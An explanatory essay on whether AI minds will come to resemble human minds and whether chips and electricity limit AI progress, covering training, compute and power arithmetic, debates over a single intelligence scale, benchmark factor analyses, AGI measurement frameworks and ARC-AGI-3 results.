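# Whether machine intelligence will resemble human intelligence, and whether energy and chips limit AI progress

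## The three questions and the basic terms

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually rest on answers to three questions, whether or not the forecaster states them. Will machines' abilities come to resemble people's? Which kinds of work will people keep? Will the supply of computer chips and electricity slow progress? The answers depend on one another, as the example of a small accounting office shows.

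Suppose the office gives an AI system a client's papers for the year and asks for a draft tax return. The system reads four hundred receipts in a minute or two and adds them up correctly, but it records a trip to Lisbon as a business expense because the client met a supplier there. The accountant knows that the client's daughter got married in Lisbon that week. She can correct the draft because she has known the client for ten years and knows things that aren't in the papers. If she tended to make the same mistakes as the system, her check would catch very little. How the office uses the system also depends on its price. At two dollars a draft, the office runs every return through the system and the accountant spends her days checking. If scarce chips pushed the price to two hundred dollars, the office would use the system only for complicated cases, and she would keep doing the simple returns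 by hand even though the system could do them.

### Making and using a large language model

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Numbers representing the input pass through layers of small units, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, without anyone writing rules of grammar or facts of geography into the program.

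Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-made data. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token. The penalty for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token, so the penalty is close to zero when the model gave that token a high probability and grows as the probability falls. The average penalty over many tokens is the pretraining loss, L. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is e^L if the logarithm is natural. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes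 the Claude models, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not consistently answer questions.

Developers then refine the base model, and much of that work is reinforcement learning, or training by reward for results. The model's answers are scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects the preferences of human judges. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether a proof is valid or code passes its tests. According to Kaplan, the things models learn at this stage include solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful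 and honest assistant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training also bear differently on whether machines will resemble people, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, while an automatic check rewards any route to the right result, including routes that no person would take.

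Inference is running a trained model to get answers. In the Safety Report's example, a model asked for a travel plan uses what it has learned about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary. Developers have found that models do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. The Safety Report illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that responded immediately answered "sugar cube" and explained away the mismatch in colour. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and answered "coffee bean".

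The better answer used more computing, which users pay for by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the client's papers total 150,000 tokens, and the reasoning and draft return total 20,000, the accounting office pays $1.20 for input and $0.80 for output, which adds up to the two dollars in the example.

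An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps. Software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and the controls of a computer. It also runs a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans again. The tax return would be a job for an agent if it also involved fetching the bank statements, writing to the client about a missing receipt and filing the form. Each turn of the loop requires another round of inference, so a long task can use far more computing than a single answer. A mistake in an early step can also spoil the later ones.

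### Compute, chips and electricity

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, used to train or run a model. People also use the word for the chips that perform these operations. The total number of operations measures the size of a job, while operations per second measure the speed of the equipment. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the Safety Report on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

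An AI chip is a processor that performs many such sums at once. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses thousands of chips, along with the network that links them, the cooling and the electrical supply. Developers need so many chips because one would be far too slow. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, the right order of magnitude for recent AI chips, would take 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to complete 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand of these chips at full speed would take 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and at 40 per cent of full speed the job would take about 29 days.

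Electricity has a similar pair of measures. Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, which electricity companies measure in watt-hours. One watt-hour is one watt sustained for one hour. A 2,000-watt kettle running for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours, the same energy as a 10-watt lamp left on for ten hours, although the kettle needs 200 times as much power.

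If each of the hundred thousand chips in a data centre draws 1,000 watts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs 100 million watts, or 100 megawatts, of power. Over 29 days it uses about 70,000 megawatt-hours of energy. A site with a grid connection of only 50 megawatts could run half as many chips and finish the same training in 58 days, using the same energy. The grid connection limits how much power a site can draw, while the electricity bill depends mainly on how much energy it uses. A shortage of power can therefore delay a model even when nothing else prevents a company from building it.

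*AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, found that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold growth a year, the largest models of 2030 would need about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the study, five years earlier. They would also need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and several gigawatts (billions of watts) of power, approaching the average demand of a large city.

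### AI in December 2026

The strongest models now contribute to original research at the highest level and can work on a technical task for a day or more. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 9 November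 Anthropic had reported that its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing, and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Less than a year earlier the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to December 2025, had listed projects lasting several days, and mathematics that requires novel insight, among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. The models' abilities remain jagged, meaning that they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

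### Ceiling, pace and cost

Someone who says that chips or electricity will limit AI may be forecasting a ceiling, a slower pace or a higher cost. A ceiling is a level of ability that machines will not pass however much time and money anyone spends. A slower pace means that the same abilities arrive later, say in 2035 instead of 2030. A higher cost means that they arrive on time, but fewer people can afford them, or people can afford them for fewer tasks. For the accounting office, a ceiling would mean that no system ever asks, unprompted, why the client was in Lisbon. With a slower pace, a system that does ask would arrive five years later, and with a higher cost, only large firms could afford it.

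The claim that there is a ceiling needs the strongest argument of the three, because the argument has to explain why no later method, chip or power station would help. A shortage doesn't explain this, since shortages can end. A list of present failures doesn't explain it either, as what happened to the Safety Report's list suggests.

Claims about pace are easier to test. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of material from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This is one company's record on one kind of text, the faster decline covers less than a year, and the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.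 AP (2026) reports that METR, an independent monitoring group, found development at Anthropic running about twice as fast as a year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore treat the doubling as an informed judgement but cannot reproduce it. These figures show no sign of a slowdown at either company, but they don't establish how long the pace will last or whether progress will later reach a limit.

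Laboratories can also choose their pace. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such a rule would delay models that the companies know how to build. The delay might be short because, according to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's reply, a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods.

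Cost can mean a developer's total spending or the price of one answer, and one can rise while the other falls. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, an increase of about ninetyfold at an annual rate. Yet in November Anthropic priced its new models below the ones they replaced. A developer's total bill grows with every training run and every new customer, while the price of an answer can drop as chips and methods improve. Total spending determines which companies can afford to build the strongest models, but an accountant deciding whether to use one cares about the price of an answer.

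### The main positions

Some people expect machine intelligence to become much like human intelligence, because machines learn from human data about the same world and good solutions to the same problems tend to look alike. Others expect it to remain different in kind. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *The space of minds* that evolution shaped animals to survive in a dangerous and social world, whereas training shapes language models to imitate text, solve set tasks and win users' approval. He grants, however, that the models remain rooted in human writing. A third group thinks the comparison is badly posed, since a machine may match people's test scores but differ from people in its errors, inner workings or aims.

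The dispute over chips and electricity is about which is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the pace at a given time, so that more of the other inputs would not help. Some think it is chips, because few factories can make the most advanced ones and a new factory takes years to build. Others think it is electricity, because power stations and grid connections also take years to build and chips are useless without power. A third group thinks neither limits progress for long, since high prices draw in new supply and better methods get the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI comes close to this last view. Its study lists chips and energy among the most credible causes of a slowdown before 2030, but finds no single compelling reason why current progress should stop by then.

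## What it means for a machine to resemble a human mind

A machine can resemble a person in its abilities, its answers and errors, its inner representations, its way of learning or its motives. Suppose a pupil and a machine each take a mathematics exam of 100 questions and get 80 right. They have the same abilities if they do equally well on every topic, such as algebra or geometry. They give the same answers if they also miss the same 20 questions and write down the same wrong results. Equal scores don't guarantee this. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only about four of the same questions (20 per cent of 20).

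A neural network and a pupil who both score 80 in an exam can also be compared by their representations, learning and motives. A representation is the list of numbers a network uses to encode an input, and its counterpart in the pupil is a pattern of brain activity. The two represent the exam alike if they treat the same things as similar, for instance if both encode "a half" and "50 per cent" as nearly the same thing. They learn alike if they reached 80 through similar lessons and a similar amount of practice. They share motives if they want the same things, and the pupil may want, for example, a place at medical school.

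### Four hard cases

If a machine and a person both get the right answers, that is only weak evidence that they are alike in any other way, because different methods can produce the same answer. A pocket calculator and a careful person with pencil and paper can both multiply two eight-digit numbers correctly, but they make different errors. The person usually goes wrong by forgetting to carry a digit. The calculator never does that, but a simple one may give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3. The calculator also stores numbers in binary, does not learn from use and has no desires.

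Chess engines outplay every person, but they select moves differently. Togelius (2026) points out in *Complementary Intelligence* that game-playing programs examine far more moves and positions than people do, whereas people follow a few lines of play and are better at judging positions. An engine's moves also serve only to win, while a person may have other aims, such as a grandfather who hopes to lose to his granddaughter.

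An exact brain emulation would be a program that reproduces the workings of one person's brain. It is only a thought experiment for now, but Yampolskiy (2014) argues in *The Universe of Minds* that anyone who thinks minds are wholly physical must accept that such programs are possible. When it started, the emulation would match the person in all five ways, so running on a computer does not by itself make a mind different in kind. Its abilities could still come to exceed the person's. If it ran a thousand times faster than the brain, it would complete a year's study in about nine hours, while learning, representing and wanting in the same way as the person.

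In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call a system outwardly familiar if it acts as people do in tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if its behaviour is produced by the same mechanisms as in people. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, measures outward familiarity in speech but doesn't test the mechanism. To pass, a chatbot has to give human answers. If the judge asks about its weekend, it may invent a walk with a sister. Giving human answers can also mean hiding abilities that people lack, so if the judge asks for the product of two eight-digit numbers, the chatbot has to stall or get it wrong.

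### The one-scale picture

Much writing about AI ranks all minds on a single scale. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, ranks below people because it can do only one thing. Next comes artificial general intelligence (AGI), at roughly human level, and then superintelligence, which exceeds people in practically every field. In a TED talk quoted by CSER, a research centre on existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described AI reaching the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", and moments later passing the physicist Ed Witten. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) marks two further levels above the human one, the first equal to the combined intellect of humanity and the second vastly beyond it.

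The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects narrow systems to broaden until they can approach each problem in several ways, as people do. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his 2005 forecast that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. On the radio programme Science Friday, he also gave 2029 as his date for AGI, meaning a computer that can do anything a person can.

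Some well-known forecasts rely on the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. In an "intelligence explosion", machines design better machines, which design better ones still, and intelligence grows exponentially. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, this needs a quantity that can grow. But someone can accept a single scale of intelligence and still expect superhuman machines to have motives quite unlike ours. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goals.

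### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against it

They first argue that the standard for "human level" intelligence shifts. People considered mastery of chess a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it, and then it no longer seemed enough.

They also say the mark is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one ability against another. Suppose a machine scores 95 at proving theorems and 40 at interpreting everyday scenes, and a person scores 50 and 95. With equal weights, the person has the higher average, 72.5 to 67.5. If proving theorems counts double, the machine has the higher average, about 77 to 65, and neither weighting is more correct.

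Their third complaint, made more cautiously, is that using people as the standard is unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they can't spell, and people have weak spots of their own, such as a very small working memory and slow arithmetic.

These complaints depend largely on a deeper premise of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, that no single measurable quantity underlies performance on every kind of task the way temperature underlies the readings of many designs of thermometer. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they see no reason to think that it belongs to the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. No list or weighting of the many possible goals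 and environments is uniquely right, so any single score for intelligence is one arbitrary summary among many.

A defender of the scale can reply that a machine that beat people at every task would come out ahead under any weighting. Bostrom's superintelligence, which greatly exceeds people "in virtually all domains of interest", comes close to this. The argument about weights is therefore stronger against claims that a machine has reached human level than against claims that one has gone far beyond it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as their architecture differs from the machine's, but this is a forecast and does not follow from the absence of a natural scale.

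They expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, which is superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. Familiar intelligence works like ours. Familiarity is a matter of degree and depends on who is judging. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. AI, they think, is stranger than either because evolution did not shape it and its makers set its goals.

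One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no change, but which a classifier labels wrongly. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to features people cannot see, and they compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

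Their argument extends one that the philosopher Susan Schneider makes in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). She uses "strict AGI" to mean a system whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from a normal person's. She calls today's chatbots savant systems because they combine extreme abilities with marked deficits, such as making up facts. Engineers may repair the deficits, but they have no reason to remove the ability to write ten pages in seconds. Machines could therefore become superintelligent without ever having been humanlike, and people who wait for a humanlike machine as a warning may miss the change. This argument holds even if intelligence forms a single scale, since a machine could pass through an overall human level with a very different mix of abilities.

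### The common factor in benchmark scores

Defenders of a single scale can also point to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. Among AI models, the correlations are strong. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. For pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. Ilić and Gignac (2024) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Psychologists summarise that human pattern with a general factor, known as g.

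Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that would account for such correlations. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. The one with the smallest error on answers they had held back treats a model's response to a question as

response = a·g + b·f + error,

where g is the model's general ability, f is an ability specific to that benchmark, and a and b are the weights of each for that question. The general factor rose with model size in a very stable way. Even so, progress on one benchmark sometimes went with losses on another.

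A simpler method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, or spread, among models. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, this first component captures a share of

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a common factor explained 90 per cent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Part of this share is due to release dates. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks rise together, much as shoe size and vocabulary do in children. After Krakauer removed the release-date trend, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 and the share fell to 77 per cent, the value the formula gives for K = 5. A strong common factor therefore remains among models of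 the same date.

The share also depends on the benchmarks. Five completely unrelated benchmarks would still give a share of 20 per cent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a share of about half in a larger and more varied collection. The gap between that figure and Krakauer's may be due as much to the choice of benchmarks as to the models.

Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend. He also subtracted the common factor from the five scores and found an average correlation of −0.24 between the remainders, which he reads as a sign of hidden specialisation. But the factor weights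 the five benchmarks almost equally, so the remainders sum to nearly zero. Five remainders that sum to zero and have similar spreads will have an average correlation of about −1/4 whatever the models are like, so the average is almost no evidence of specialisation.

A strong common factor in benchmark scores doesn't show what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on each.

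Epoch AI found a slight hint of the contingent world in a second component, which was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. The top five were all older versions of Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and Claude's developer had concentrated on agentic coding. Epoch AI does not treat the pattern as strong evidence.

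If the resemblance is deep, training on tasks with automatic checks should also improve work that can't be checked automatically, whereas if it is contingent, developers have to produce each improvement separately.

A common factor among models is also little help in comparing them with people, because a factor describes only the group that took the tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models and 11 people a search game in which tokens are hidden in boxes and the player should avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of past moves, so their difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record but had trouble using the information in front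 of them, and several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 0.631 to 0.989 when a text description accompanied the picture.

The factor also has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's capability index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The index can show that one model is ahead of another and help predict how a model will do on similar benchmarks. A forecaster who says that intelligence is growing exponentially has to assume a unit that the scores do not provide.

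On this evidence, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are too pessimistic about ranking language models against one another, since a single score captures much of what benchmarks measure. Their argument is stronger for comparisons between models and people.

### The space of possible minds

In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman offered an alternative to placing minds on a scale. He proposed studying them as a varied family instead of dividing the world into things with minds and things without. As Yampolskiy summarises it, Sloman thought that the space of possible minds has many discontinuities. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain those abilities by how each mind works inside. He later added, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, that they should study niches, the sets of requirements that different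 minds meet. Shanahan's *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) takes up the idea and includes extraterrestrial minds and every kind of AI that people might build.

Some writers argue that AI will be alien because the space of possible minds is so large, but the size of that space is a poor guide to how much minds differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, pictures a huge map on which all humans fit in a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger one for all biological life, with other minds filling the rest. Yampolskiy offers a proof that the space is infinite, in which a mind whose favourite number is N is copied with the number changed to N + 1, and the step is repeated forever. These infinitely many minds are nearly identical, so the number of possible minds does not measure how far apart they are. A forecast depends on which part of the space engineers will reach, and a model trained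 on human writing does not start from a random point in it.

Togelius treats each type of intelligence as a vector, an arrow whose direction represents a mix of abilities and whose length represents how strong they are. The vectors for search programs, language models and people point in different directions, and progress in one direction may count for little in another. He says both that AI surpassed human intelligence long ago, many times, and that it never will.

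Togelius is probably right that no machine will ever have exactly the human mix of abilities, but a machine with a different mix could still exceed people at every one of them. If a vector's direction represents the mix of abilities and its length represents their overall level, a vector of length L at an angle θ to the human one reaches a distance of L cos θ in the human direction. With a human vector of length 1 and an angle of 80 degrees, which is a large difference in kind, a machine vector of length 1 reaches only 0.17 in the human direction, but one of length 6 reaches 1.04, which is further than the human vector.

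Togelius would rather have researchers build on the differences between human and machine intelligence than try to remove them. He suggests using AI for work that people can't or don't want to do, such as making sense of Wi-Fi reflections or controlling the minor characters in a video game. If developers followed that advice, machines would stay unlike people partly by design.

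## Whether machines will have the same strengths and weaknesses as people

People's abilities tend to come in clusters. Someone who can solve a quadratic equation can almost certainly work out the change from a ten-pound note, so an employer who has seen them do the algebra doesn't test their arithmetic. The abilities of large language models cluster differently, and a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar to people.

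Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that a model's success at one task is a poor guide to how it will do at a similar one. One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such irrelevant details than on the same problems without them. These details may also confuse a child who can solve the plain version, but they would confuse few people who do advanced mathematics.

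Mitchell adds that exams designed for people, such as the bar exam, assume that candidates haven't memorised thousands of books, so we can infer less from a model's pass than from a young lawyer's. The strong correlations among benchmark scores are consistent with her point, because they compare models with one another.

Mitchell's evidence comes mostly from older models, and the gaps are partly predictable. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of professional tasks, found that two rival models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, had similar strengths and weaknesses. Both scored roughly 55 to 85 per cent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but below 25 per cent in education. The paper suggests uneven training is part of the reason. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, calls "jagged" an imprecise word. It argues that reasoning models do well in fields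 they know enough about, if their training included exact feedback on answers. If that is right, someone who knows what developers trained a model on can predict many of its weak spots. Most users don't know this and expect a model to do equally well on tasks that look alike to them, so the gaps will still surprise them.

### Two yardsticks from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to compare AI with people across the whole range of cognitive abilities. For them, AGI is AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical analysis of test scores and which underlies most professional IQ tests. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as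 AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
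| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick out the largest number in a list | 3 | 3 |
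| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. The largest remaining gap was in storing new memories, where both models scored zero. Users work around this by giving the model long documents to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because a strength in working memory hides a weakness in long-term memory. They think it stops working on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

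The framework covers only part of the human profile. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), it omits six physical or sensory domains from the psychologists' longer list, which includes smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. They warn that a system could score 90 in total with zero for memory storage, leaving it with a kind of amnesia that the total wouldn't show.

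*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this problem by varying an exponent, p, that controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. In the usual formula for such averages, with domain scores x₁ to x₁₀ between 0 and 1, the overall score is

((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent. With p = ½ it scores 49 per cent. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any domain is zero, so GPT-5's score approaches zero. The less a reader thinks other strengths can make up for missing memory, the lower the p they will prefer.

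In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models had come out since. The zero for memory storage may no longer hold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's coding agent can now keep notes when the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, fills up, and the model can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. Whether this counts as memory is debatable. The framework tests whether a system can recall an earlier conversation, and a searchable record might be enough for that. But its discussion of remedies suggests a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, which would be closer to how a person learns from experience.

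Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same private tests of each faculty to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of those adults the system outperforms, without combining the results into a total score.

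This allows a direct comparison with people, but "human level" can still mean several things. One proposed profile is a system above the median in all ten faculties. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all ten. The true share is higher because human abilities correlate, but a system that met the standard would still be more evenly capable than most people.

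Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with hypothetical systems rather than scoring real ones, because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. They named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. These five faculties make up half of the profile, and nobody could say with much confidence where machines stood on them.

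### ARC-AGI-3

Researchers had carefully measured one weakness of machines, their limited ability to learn an unfamiliar task quickly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games that test this ability. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and on each turn presses a key or selects a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In one game, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, so knowledge from books is of little use.

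To set a human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation invited 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished. ARC Prize therefore describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean a typical person solves them all. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

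The score rewards economy as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a actions, the level earns

(h / a)²,

up to a cap. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 per cent for the level, and one that never finishes earns nothing. Later levels count for more. Testers stop a run at five times the human number of actions, when finishing would earn only 4 per cent, so a very low total can hide some slow progress.

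ARC Prize changed two parts of this method in the spring. The baseline had been the second-best player on each level, so one person's lucky choice could set the standard. It is now the median player among those who finished the level. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score from 100 to 115 per cent, so that one slow level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. It put the combined effect at about half a percentage point. The April paper already describes the median baseline, so the change doesn't explain the jump in scores later in the year.

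At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why the two models scored so low. By its sixth step in the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the bucket and which poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 treated another game as a version of the old arcade game Breakout. In a third game, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then carried the theory into the second level and got stuck. This resembles what Mitchell describes, since success on one level did not predict success on the next.

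In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard set-up, used for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses the context management that OpenAI built for Astra, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

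This difference mattered far more than how long the model reasoned. Across six levels of reasoning effort, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's context management. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent when it kept its earlier working. Much of its difficulty in the standard set-up therefore came from losing that working between moves, which is a problem of memory more than inference.

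With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6 per cent, using fewer actions than the median player on 96 per cent of levels and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The 62.7 per cent is harder to interpret. A machine could get that score by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, since (1/1.26)² is about 0.63, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest.

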